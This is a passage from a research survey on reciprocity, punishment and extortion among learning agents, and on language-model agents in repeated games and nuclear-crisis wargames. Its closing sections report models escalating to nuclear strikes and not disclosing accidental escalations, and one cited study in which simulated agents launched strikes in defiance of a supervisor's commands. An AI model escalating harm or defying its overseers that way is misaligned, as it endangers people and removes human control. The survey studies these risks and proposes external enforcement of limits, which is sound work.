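These results depend on having a population. Small random errors in the learning steps also led agents with equal rates close to generous tit for tat, but an isolated pair with the same errors still ended in mutual defection. Groups of ten had mixed results. This kind of learning is a poor way for two agents that meet only each other to find a response rule.

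Slow change also helped cooperation in the model in *Directed reciprocity subverts cooperation in highly adaptive populations* (Herings, Peeters and Tenev, 2024). Sixty agents sit in a circle, and each helps both of its neighbours, one of them, or neither. In each period, an agent either keeps its strategy, with a probability called inertia, or copies whichever strategy earned the most on average among itself and its two neighbours. Directed reciprocity is the probability that an agent helping only one neighbour chooses the one that has just helped it.

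In about 12 million simulations, Herings and colleagues found that more inertia led to more help at almost every level of reciprocity. Raising reciprocity increased help when inertia was high, reduced it when inertia was low, and first reduced and then increased it when inertia was medium.

The harm comes from agents that help only one neighbour. Reciprocity directs their help to neighbours that return it, so they do better and displace agents that help both neighbours and therefore give twice as much. When agents adapt quickly, reciprocity doesn't reduce the number of egoists enough to make up for this loss. Although these agents imitate their neighbours instead of learning from their own rewards, and can punish only by helping someone else, the finding suggests that reciprocity can protect partial cooperation at the expense of full cooperation.

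### Learning to pay for punishment

Imposing a fine reduces the punisher's own reward, so a selfish learner needs a reason to do it. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025), in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, tested whether such agents would learn to punish. Groups of five agents played the prisoner's dilemma in pairs for ten rounds at a time. The agents used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action. They had separate networks for choosing partners, playing and punishing.

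After each round, an agent could fine its own partner (direct punishment), or an uninvolved agent could fine one of the players (third-party punishment). A fine took 3 points from its target and 10 from the punisher. If the target had defected, the punisher got back 7 points under one scheme, for a net loss of 3, and 12 under the other, for a net gain of 2.

Under the first scheme, agents never learned to punish, and cooperation failed. Choosing partners by reputation didn't help, even though punishing a defector improved an agent's reputation twice as much as cooperating did. Under the second scheme, cooperation emerged in every version of the experiment.

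The 12-point payment is a large subsidy. Dasgupta and Musolesi compare it to letting punishers take an offender's property, but the offender loses only 3 points, so most of the payment must come from elsewhere. A platform could fund it, but two agents on their own could not.

The next table compares the types of punishment under the second scheme.

| Who could punish | Cooperation | Total reward | Punishment of cooperators |
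|---|---|---|---|
| Partner | Lowest | Highest | Common early on, then almost none |
| Third party | Higher | Lower | Continued |
| Both | Highest and fastest | Lowest | Continued |

The group with the most cooperation earned the least because unjust punishment destroyed so many points. Fining a cooperator reduced the total by 13 points, while fining a defector reduced it by only 1 after counting the bounty. Agents with both types of punishment also had twice as many opportunities to punish unjustly.

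When agents could fine only their partners, they often punished cooperators during the first 140 or so episodes, and cooperation didn't rise sharply until about episode 350. Before then, they met many defectors and learned whom to punish. With third-party punishment, cooperation spread sooner, which may have left agents too few defectors to learn from. Choosing partners by reputation raised cooperation somewhat under direct punishment and smoothed out small cycles of defection and punishment.

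The size of each fine was fixed, so these agents learned when to punish but not how hard. The only actions were also cooperate and defect, so there were no small deviations that might have warranted smaller fines.

### Fines that depend on the harm

Tang, Kong and colleagues developed a method with graded fines in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* (2026). Each agent first trains a network to predict which of another agent's possible actions would hurt it most. The network assigns higher probabilities to more harmful actions. It doesn't predict which action the other agent will take.

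If the other agent then takes an action whose probability is above the average for all available actions, the agent treats it as a defection. The most harmful action draws the full fine, which is the maximum. Any other defection draws a fraction of it, equal to that action's probability divided by the highest one. Tang and colleagues set the full fine high enough to offset the gain from defecting, and in their main experiments a fine took as much from the punisher as from its target. In Coins, where a stolen coin is worth 1 point, the full fine was 1.1 points.

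They tested the grading in a game in which agents could contribute 0, 0.1, 0.2 or a full unit to a common fund. The fines were 100%, 79%, 70% and 0% of the maximum, whereas fines proportional to the shortfall would have been 100%, 90%, 80% and 0%. The response is steepest near full defection, where a saturating response is flattest, so an agent that contributes very little still has a reason not to drop to zero. The method also has a threshold, since it does not punish any action whose probability is at or below the average.

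The method depended on the trained network. Two agents using the full method earned a combined 24.6 points in Coins, but only 0.01 with an untrained network, which led them to punish the wrong actions. In a foraging game with 12 agents, the same change reduced the total from 439 to 61.

Some of the comparison methods gave agents extra reward for punishing. In Coins, agents trained with one of these methods learned to punish every action and never learned to collect coins. Dasgupta and Musolesi's bounty avoids this problem because it rewards agents only for punishing defectors, but it requires someone to verify who defected.

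Tang and colleagues don't need a bounty because their agents can't choose whether to punish. The method sets every fine, and the agents learn only how to play. This avoids the problem that the agents in the first scheme couldn't overcome. But an owner who cared only about their own agent's score would have a reason to remove the punishment module and leave the punishing to others.

Learners may also need larger fines than the theoretical minimum. In a public goods game with five agents, an agent that kept its unit gained 0.4 points, and each of the other four could fine it. In theory, four fines above 0.1 each are enough to outweigh that gain. In simulations with fines of 0.2, agents cooperated fully only if the punisher lost 0.4 points or less for each fine it imposed. With fines of 0.3, they cooperated fully at every punisher loss tested, up to 1.4 points.

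To save costs, an agent also punishes less often if its fines don't reduce a partner's defections. It divides the game into periods and lowers its probability of punishing according to the share of past periods in which punishment failed. Under the published formula, a partner that always defects is certain to be punished in each of the first three periods, but the chance falls to 50% in the fourth and 10% in the twelfth. Over the first hundred periods, the partner pays about 7% of the fines it would have paid if the probability had not fallen.

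This is sensible against a partner that can't change, but it lets other partners gain later by resisting punishment now, as in Wolff's model of retaliation. In the experiments, an ordinary learner became more cooperative when punished, but a partner that looked far enough ahead could accept the early fines and then defect with almost no punishment. When both agents used the method in Coins, always punishing gave nearly the same combined reward (24.617 points instead of 24.628), so an agent that expects strategic partners loses little by never relenting.

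### Rewarding an agent for settling the balance

Zhou and colleagues call their agents Reciprocators. Each keeps the running total described in the previous section, which compares what its partner has done to it with what it has done in return. During training, the agent receives a bonus equal to

balance × effect of its current action on the partner's expected payoff.

If the partner has reduced the agent's expected payoff by 2 points, the balance is −2. If the agent then lowers the partner's payoff by 1.5 points, it gets a bonus of 3 and the balance rises to −0.5. Once the balance is positive, further punishment reduces the agent's reward. The bonus is proportional to the size of the balance and has no ceiling, but each punishment raises the balance, so the next one of the same size earns a smaller bonus. The agent may also give up some of its real payoff to earn the bonus, and the researchers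 had to set the bonus's weight by hand.

Reciprocators played against several other learners in a prisoner's dilemma with negative payoffs, about −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. These learners included LOLA, which takes account of a partner's next learning step, and MFOS, which learns over many training runs how to influence a partner's learning. The table shows each row agent's average payoff against each column agent.

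| Agent | Reciprocator | Ordinary learner | LOLA | MFOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −1.03 | −1.05 | −1.06 |
| Ordinary learner | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.52 | −1.88 |
| LOLA | −1.08 | −1.30 | −1.09 | −1.02 |
| MFOS | −0.98 | −0.65 | −1.02 | −1.01 |

Two ordinary learners ended up close to mutual defection, but an ordinary learner cooperated when paired with a Reciprocator. MFOS exploited the ordinary learner, scoring −0.65 to the learner's −1.88. Against a Reciprocator, its advantage was only 0.08 points.

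In Coins, two Reciprocators learned to collect mostly their own coins and earned about 8 points each per 32 steps. In earlier work, LOLA agents that had to estimate their partner's strategy earned about 2. An ordinary learner also learned to leave a Reciprocator's coins alone when trained against it. MFOS did well against the same learner by reaching the coins first, which is less useful.

Reciprocators have a weakness similar to that of Pant and Yu's moving average. They measure the effect of an action against what the partner usually does, so an action that the partner always takes eventually has no measured effect. Zhou and colleagues saw this in the prisoner's dilemma. Once an ordinary learner cooperated predictably, its cooperation stopped earning credit, and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. The bonus then turned negative and pushed the Reciprocator back towards cooperation,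 and the cycle repeated.

By the same logic, a partner that always defects would eventually stop adding to the balance. The researchers update the baseline slowly, using games from many earlier episodes, so that a partner can't easily manipulate it, but this only delays the problem.

### How to extort a learner

MFOS's success against the ordinary learner shows that adapting to a partner can be a disadvantage. Even a fixed strategy can exploit a learner if cooperating always gives the learner a slightly higher payoff than defecting. Press and Dyson described a family of such extortionate strategies in 2012. One of them, for the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, works as follows.

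| Previous round | Chance that the extortioner cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | 1/2 |
| Only the partner cooperated | 7/26 |
| Both defected | 0 |

The extortioner's average gain over the mutual defection payoff of 1 is three times the partner's, whatever the partner does. A partner that always defects gets 1 point a round. One that always cooperates gets 1.91, while the extortioner gets 3.73. Since 1.91 is the most the partner can get, a learner that keeps improving its own payoff ends up cooperating all the time.

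*Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) shows a similar effect in a market where firms choose how much to produce. One firm used a fixed strategy from the wider family that includes extortion. Its rival repeatedly adjusted its own response probabilities by 0.001 to increase its profit. The rival's average profit gradually approached what it would earn by choosing the cooperative quantity in every round. Strategies in this family need not be extortionate, so a fixed rule can also lead a learner to cooperate on fair terms.

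An exploiter that learns can do better than a fixed extortioner. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one agent trained to influence how another learned. The first agent averaged 3.96 points while its partner averaged 0.1, less than the partner would have scored under mutual defection. The first agent cooperated often at first, then much less, held that level for a while to keep its partner cooperating, and finally cooperated even less. The partner could have done better by always defecting, but it never learned to.

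A partner can resist extortion by playing tit for tat. Tit for tat makes the two players' average payoffs equal, and the extortioner's rule allows equal payoffs only at 1 point each. Resisting this way lowers the partner's average payoff by 0.91 points a round and the extortioner's by 2.73. An extortioner with a fixed strategy won't change in response, but one that learns might.

### Anticipating how a partner will learn

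An agent using LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, 2018) calculates how its current behaviour will change its partner's next learning step and takes this into account in its own learning. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts the researchers' surprise when two such agents discovered tit for tat without being told to reciprocate, while ordinary learners kept defecting.

LOLA's calculation requires knowledge of how the partner learns. LOLA also treats its partner as an ordinary learner, which is wrong if the partner is another LOLA agent. MFOS avoids both problems, but it has to practise against partners that can be repeatedly reset to their starting state, which a real partner is unlikely to allow.

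Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, obtained cooperation without either requirement. Their agents used sequence models, networks that take the whole history of a game as input and can therefore adapt to a partner within a single game. The agents played a 100-round prisoner's dilemma, with half of their training games against another learner and half against a randomly generated fixed strategy. They had to infer which type of partner they had from its moves. Over ten random seeds, the agents learned to cooperate with each other under both training algorithms tested.

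To trace the process in stages, the researchers first trained agents only against fixed strategies. These agents learned to identify each strategy and adopt the best response during the game. A new agent trained against one of these adaptive agents learned to extort it. When the researchers paired two extortionate agents and continued training, each pressured the other to cooperate more. Both gave in, first within games and later through further training, until they cooperated. Two fixed extortioners of the kind in the table would instead get 1 point each, because neither would ever adjust.

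Two further tests support this explanation. Agents trained only against another learner ended up defecting, and so did agents that were told at the start of each game which partner they faced. Agents in both groups had no reason to adapt to their partners during a game, so their partners could not extort them.

Susceptibility to extortion can therefore lead to cooperation if both agents are susceptible, but if only one is, the other takes most of the gains. The result also requires that agents don't know who their partner is, and in a long relationship they usually do. Weis and colleagues used a game with two actions, so their results don't show whether such agents would learn milder responses to smaller deviations.

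### What learners find in a fixed rule

The weakness a learner finds depends partly on how it searches. A tolerance for small deviations is the easiest to find, because each slight increase in withholding slightly raises the learner's reward until the withholding reaches the partner's threshold for punishing. A learner that makes only small changes will increase its withholding to just below that threshold and stay there.

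A ceiling that is too low is harder to find. In the earlier 3 tanh(d) example, the partner's net result falls until the deviation reaches about 1.15, then rises and eventually becomes positive. A learner that starts near cooperation and takes small steps will return to cooperation, while one that starts at 1.5 will keep increasing its deviation. Since training often begins with random actions, the same rule can deter one learner but not another with the same goal. A learner that also tries large changes may find the profitable region from any starting point.

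To fully exploit an agent that forgets, a partner has to time its defections. Against Pant and Yu's five-round average, it would defect every sixth round. A learner that sees only the previous round can't learn this timing, but one that sees the whole history, like those of Weis and colleagues, could.

A designer who tests a rule against a single learner may miss serious weaknesses. The test should use learners that start from different levels of cooperation, including some that make large changes to their strategy and some with long memories. It should also continue after the partner appears to have settled on cooperation, because exploiting some weaknesses benefits the partner only after many rounds.

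McAvoy and Nowak (2019), in *Reactive Learning Strategies for Iterated Games*, studied agents in two-action games whose probability of cooperating depends on what both players did in the previous round. If none of these probabilities is 0 or 1, testing eleven partner strategies is enough to determine every combination of average payoffs that the two players can reach. The highest partner payoff among the eleven is the most that any partner can get, however it learns.

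McAvoy and Nowak also examined a more gradual version of each rule. The agent adjusts its previous probability of cooperating according to the partner's last move, rather than using its own actual move, which was partly a matter of chance. Suppose an agent's original rule is to cooperate with probability 0.9 if both players cooperated, and 0.5 if only the partner did. If its last probability was 0.6 and the partner cooperated, its next probability is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74.

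They proved that a partner can reach a combination of average payoffs against the gradual version only if it can also reach that combination against the original. Making a response of this type more gradual therefore never increases what a partner can gain in the long run. The proof uses average payoffs over an unlimited number of rounds, so it doesn't rule out short-term gains. A partner that discounts the future may still profit if part of the punishment comes later.

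## Language-model agents in repeated games and simulated crises

The agents in the previous section played for rewards and learned from them how to respond to defection. A language model, which is trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, starts a game with tendencies that nobody designed for that game. Researchers describe the rules and the history of play in a prompt, and the model replies with its next move.

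### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. When one partner defected in the first round and cooperated in every later one, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, as a player using the grim trigger strategy would. The result stayed the same when the researchers changed the order of the options, their labels or the units of the payoffs.

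GPT-4 did start cooperating again, in round 3, when the researchers told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes. When they told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds. Constant defection earns the most against a partner that never retaliates, and GPT-4 had also been told when the game would end. Its seemingly unforgiving play may therefore be partly self-interested.

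*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) repeats the view that language models have difficulty restoring trust after a betrayal, but the studies it cites are from 2023 and 2024, and newer models differ from each other. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports how often each model cooperated after its opponent cooperated and after its opponent defected. The last column below applies the earlier formula for reactive strategies to these rates to predict how often two copies of the same model would cooperate in a long game.

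| Model | After cooperation | After defection | Predicted long-run cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% | 5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | 21% |

Anthropic's two Claude models came close to tit for tat. Google's models in the same study were closer to grim trigger, with almost no forgiveness. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more after a defection than after cooperation, which gives a partner a reason to defect.

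According to the study, forgiving 4% to 9% of defections prevents a pair from getting stuck in mutual defection, but only over a long period. If two agents always return cooperation and forgive 4.5% of defections, a single mistake leads to 21 retaliations on average, more than can fit in a ten-round game. Claude Opus 4.6 also defected in 7.2% of the rounds that followed cooperation, so it was more likely to start a conflict than to end one. The predictions may be too low if many of these defections came in the last round, when retaliation was no longer possible. They also assume that a model responds only to the previous move, although its prompt can contain the whole history.

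There is less evidence on how models handle noise. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Claude was markedly sensitive to mistaken actions in an earlier benchmark. The paper repeated that benchmark with four newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, but this bias doesn't show that a model can recover from a mistake.

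Games with two actions also can't show whether a model punishes small offences mildly. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports one observation from a market game in which two firms choose how much to produce. By the game's profit formula, joint profit is highest when each firm produces 3.75 units. The researchers made one firm produce 5.625 units, 1.875 above that level. The language-model agent running the other firm responded by producing 5 units, 1.25 above it. This response was two-thirds the size of the offence, and the agent returned to 3.75 once the first firm had cut back to 2.5.

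This looks like a graded response with a slope below 1, but each firm would also produce 5 units if neither cooperated, so the agent may have just switched from the cooperative quantity to the selfish one. Researchers would need to test offences of several sizes to tell the two explanations apart.

### How far prompts change the response

A role written into the prompt can affect cooperation more than the partner's behavior does. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), two GPT players told to care about fairness cooperated nearly 100% of the time over five rounds. A fair player paired with a selfish one cooperated less than 20% of the time, and two selfish players cooperated less than 10% of the time. Both types rarely returned to cooperation after a round of mutual defection.

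*Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that models often reversed their behaviour when the prompt changed from English to Vietnamese. In Vietnamese, GPT-4o and Mistral strongly favoured defection even when the researchers had given both players cooperative personalities.

Because of such effects, *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) argues that researchers should vary the prompt before drawing conclusions about a model. Its audit varies the description of the player, the wording of the instructions and the format of the game's history, while keeping the game and its payoffs fixed. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) applies a similar test to GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, with 30 runs per condition. By this standard, a cooperation rate measured with only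 one prompt can't be attributed to the model alone.

### Paying to punish

Letting language-model agents pay to fine each other often makes them contribute less to a shared fund. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), the option to punish lowered contributions in four of the nine models where a comparison was possible, whereas it raises them in human groups. Contributions fell most in the models that punished most, and didn't change in the two that never punished.

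*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that fines did not increase cooperation at any model size. The fines an agent received in one round had almost no relation to the fines it imposed in the next, so the agents were not retaliating. Some fined the most generous contributor in the first round. The researchers also gave the same fine four different names and concluded that its cost, not its name, was reducing cooperation.

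### Payne's nuclear crises

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the worst an agent can do is stop cooperating. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied a setting where agents can do far more harm. He had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, making 21 games and 329 turns.

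On every turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the other's next action. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. They chose at the same time from an escalation ladder of 30 options. The models received only descriptions of the options, not the numbers in this table.

| Value | Options |
|---|---|
| −95 to −5 | Eight concessions, from complete surrender to a symbolic gesture |
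| 0 | Return to the positions held before the crisis |
| 3 to 100 | Eleven diplomatic, economic and conventional military measures |
| 125 to 350 | Four nuclear signals and threats |
| 450 to 725 | Three levels of nuclear strikes |
| 850 and 950 | Threats of an all-out nuclear attack |
| 1000 | All-out nuclear war |

The side that chose the higher action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of 5 points won the game. Some scenarios had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. The others could run for up to 40 turns.

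| Model | Games reaching 450 or more | Games reaching 850 or more | Games reaching 1000 | Average action, no deadline | Average action, deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 187 | 198 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 183 | 180 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 78 | 200 |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games. This count covers every action valued at 450 or more, including the threats at 850 and 950, which involve no strike. Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives the figure as about 75%.

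No model chose a concession, partly because under the rules a concession gives up territory and the winning conditions don't count casualties. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions. For actions of 450 or more, the main text gives a rate of 18%, but a breakdown by model gives 14% (4 of 28).

GPT-5.2's games show how a rival can exploit restraint. Without a deadline, it usually stayed at low escalation levels and lost all four games against other models, which learned that they could escalate safely. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, neither went above level 125 in 40 turns. With a deadline, GPT-5.2 won six of eight games and reached level 450 or higher in all eight. Its stated reason for a nuclear strike on the last turn of one game was that it would otherwise certainly lose.

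### Accidents and ceilings

Payne also added noise. At nuclear levels, each action had a 5% to 15% chance of an accident that moved it up the ladder by one to three options. Only the side that had the accident knew it was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, but no model told its opponent that an escalation had been a mistake, even though the prompts raised the possibility. Opponents treated accidents as deliberate. A strategy such as contrite tit for tat can't work here, because the two sides don't agree on who is at fault.

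Accidents can also push an agent past its ceiling. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war (1000) twice without choosing it, when accidents raised its chosen actions of 725 in one game and 950 in another. Claude Sonnet 4 never went above 850, but a two-step accident from there would have led to all-out war. The highest action that an accident could not turn into all-out war was 575. To keep actual harm below some level, an agent therefore has to set its ceiling below that level by at least the size of the largest likely error.

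### Provoked and unprovoked escalation

A response function prescribes no punishment for a partner that hasn't deviated, but the agent may still attack for other reasons. A ceiling on punishment therefore limits only provoked escalation.

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence of unprovoked escalation. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight nations for 14 days, choosing from 27 actions. The researchers scored every action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear strike. Before the start, one nation had invaded another in the first scenario, one had carried out a cyberattack in the second, and nothing had happened in the third, neutral scenario. The table gives the average escalation score over ten runs.

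| Model | Neutral | Invasion | Cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 21.9 | 17.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 5.5 | 5.8 |

An earlier attack made little difference, and most of the gaps between scenarios are within the margin of error. In the neutral scenario, every model had a positive score after the first turn, before any nation had done anything to another. GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.2 to 26.0 by the end. Part of this rise may have been provoked, because the nations could respond to each other from the second day on. The neutral scenario also had some conflict built in, since the prompts gave some nations the goal of changing the world order.

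Payne's games are harder to divide in this way. He reports how often opponents backed down after a nuclear action, but not how often they would have escalated anyway. One side in each game had the role of aggressor, which encouraged an unprovoked first move. Because both sides moved at once, the models often acted on predictions of the opponent's move. For example, GPT-5.2's stated reason for choosing 725 was to match a nuclear strike that it had only predicted.

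Such anticipatory escalation can bypass a ceiling on punishment, because the agent responds to a deviation that hasn't happened. A designer could require the agent to respond only to observed actions, and also limit how far it may escalate beyond the opponent's last action. In Payne's game, an agent under these limits would sometimes lose territory to a surprise attack.

### Objections to the crisis simulations

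Payne's sample is small, as he acknowledges. GPT-5.2 won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. If deadlines had no effect, a difference at least this large in the same direction would still occur by chance about 3% of the time. The change in its average action, from 78 to 200, is better evidence that its behaviour changed, but it doesn't show that the deadline caused the change, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, the models read that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered" when the alternative was national annihilation.

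*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran all his simulations in English, and cites Lamparth et al., who found that changes to a crisis scenario significantly affected models' responses. An informal test of a newer model suggests that even a country's name can matter. In *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, Fitoussi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 whether to destroy a missile battery that was about to kill 1,000 civilians on the model's own side, if the strike would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. It chose to strike in 27 of 32 trials when the enemy civilians were Chinese, in 21 when they came from a fictional country and in none when they were American. Claude Opus 5.5 did not show the same pattern. This is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to generalise from one scenario, or from one model to another made by the same company.

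League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, object that nobody yet knows whether the escalation in such wargames comes from the model, the prompt or the rules. Payne's rules reward the side that escalates further, so a model that escalates may only be playing to win. Running the same scenarios under rules that penalise both sides for nuclear use would help separate these explanations.

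The simulations also don't resemble any known use of these models. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The more realistic concern is that models will advise the people who make them. Tong Zhao of Princeton University, whom Jacobs quotes in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, says that major powers already use AI in wargames, but that it is unclear how much they use it in real military decisions. He expects planners to have stronger reasons to rely on AI when they have very little time. People can reject an adviser's recommendation, but none of these simulations included that step.

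### Attempts to limit escalation

Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether they could restrain a model with simple changes to either its prompt or its temperature, which controls how random its output is. They ran the neutral scenario from Rivera and colleagues ten times per condition with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training.

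| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None, temperature 1 | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Prompt to weigh goals against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Prompt to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Asking the model to write its own thoughts on de-escalation worked much better and reduced nuclear actions from an average of 0.08 per nation to zero. The nations still became more aggressive over time. On the last day, the score was 6.5 with the de-escalation prompt and 11.1 without it.

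This experiment measured escalation in general, in a scenario with no initial attack, so it doesn't show whether the prompt limits retaliation. The closest test of retaliation is Akata and colleagues' experiment, where a remark about mistakes led GPT-4 to forgive a defection. None of these studies gave a language-model agent a limit on punishment and measured whether the agent kept to it, whether the agent still deterred its partner and whether the pair recovered.

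Instructing a model to limit its retaliation may not reliably keep it within that limit. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5, in which simulated agents launched nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Better reasoning did not reduce the risk. A program outside the model could enforce the limit by replacing any action above it with the highest one allowed. Researchers could test this program by running the same model with and without it against three opponents: one that escalates once, one that keeps escalating and one that never escalates. Any escalation against the third opponent would be unprovoked.
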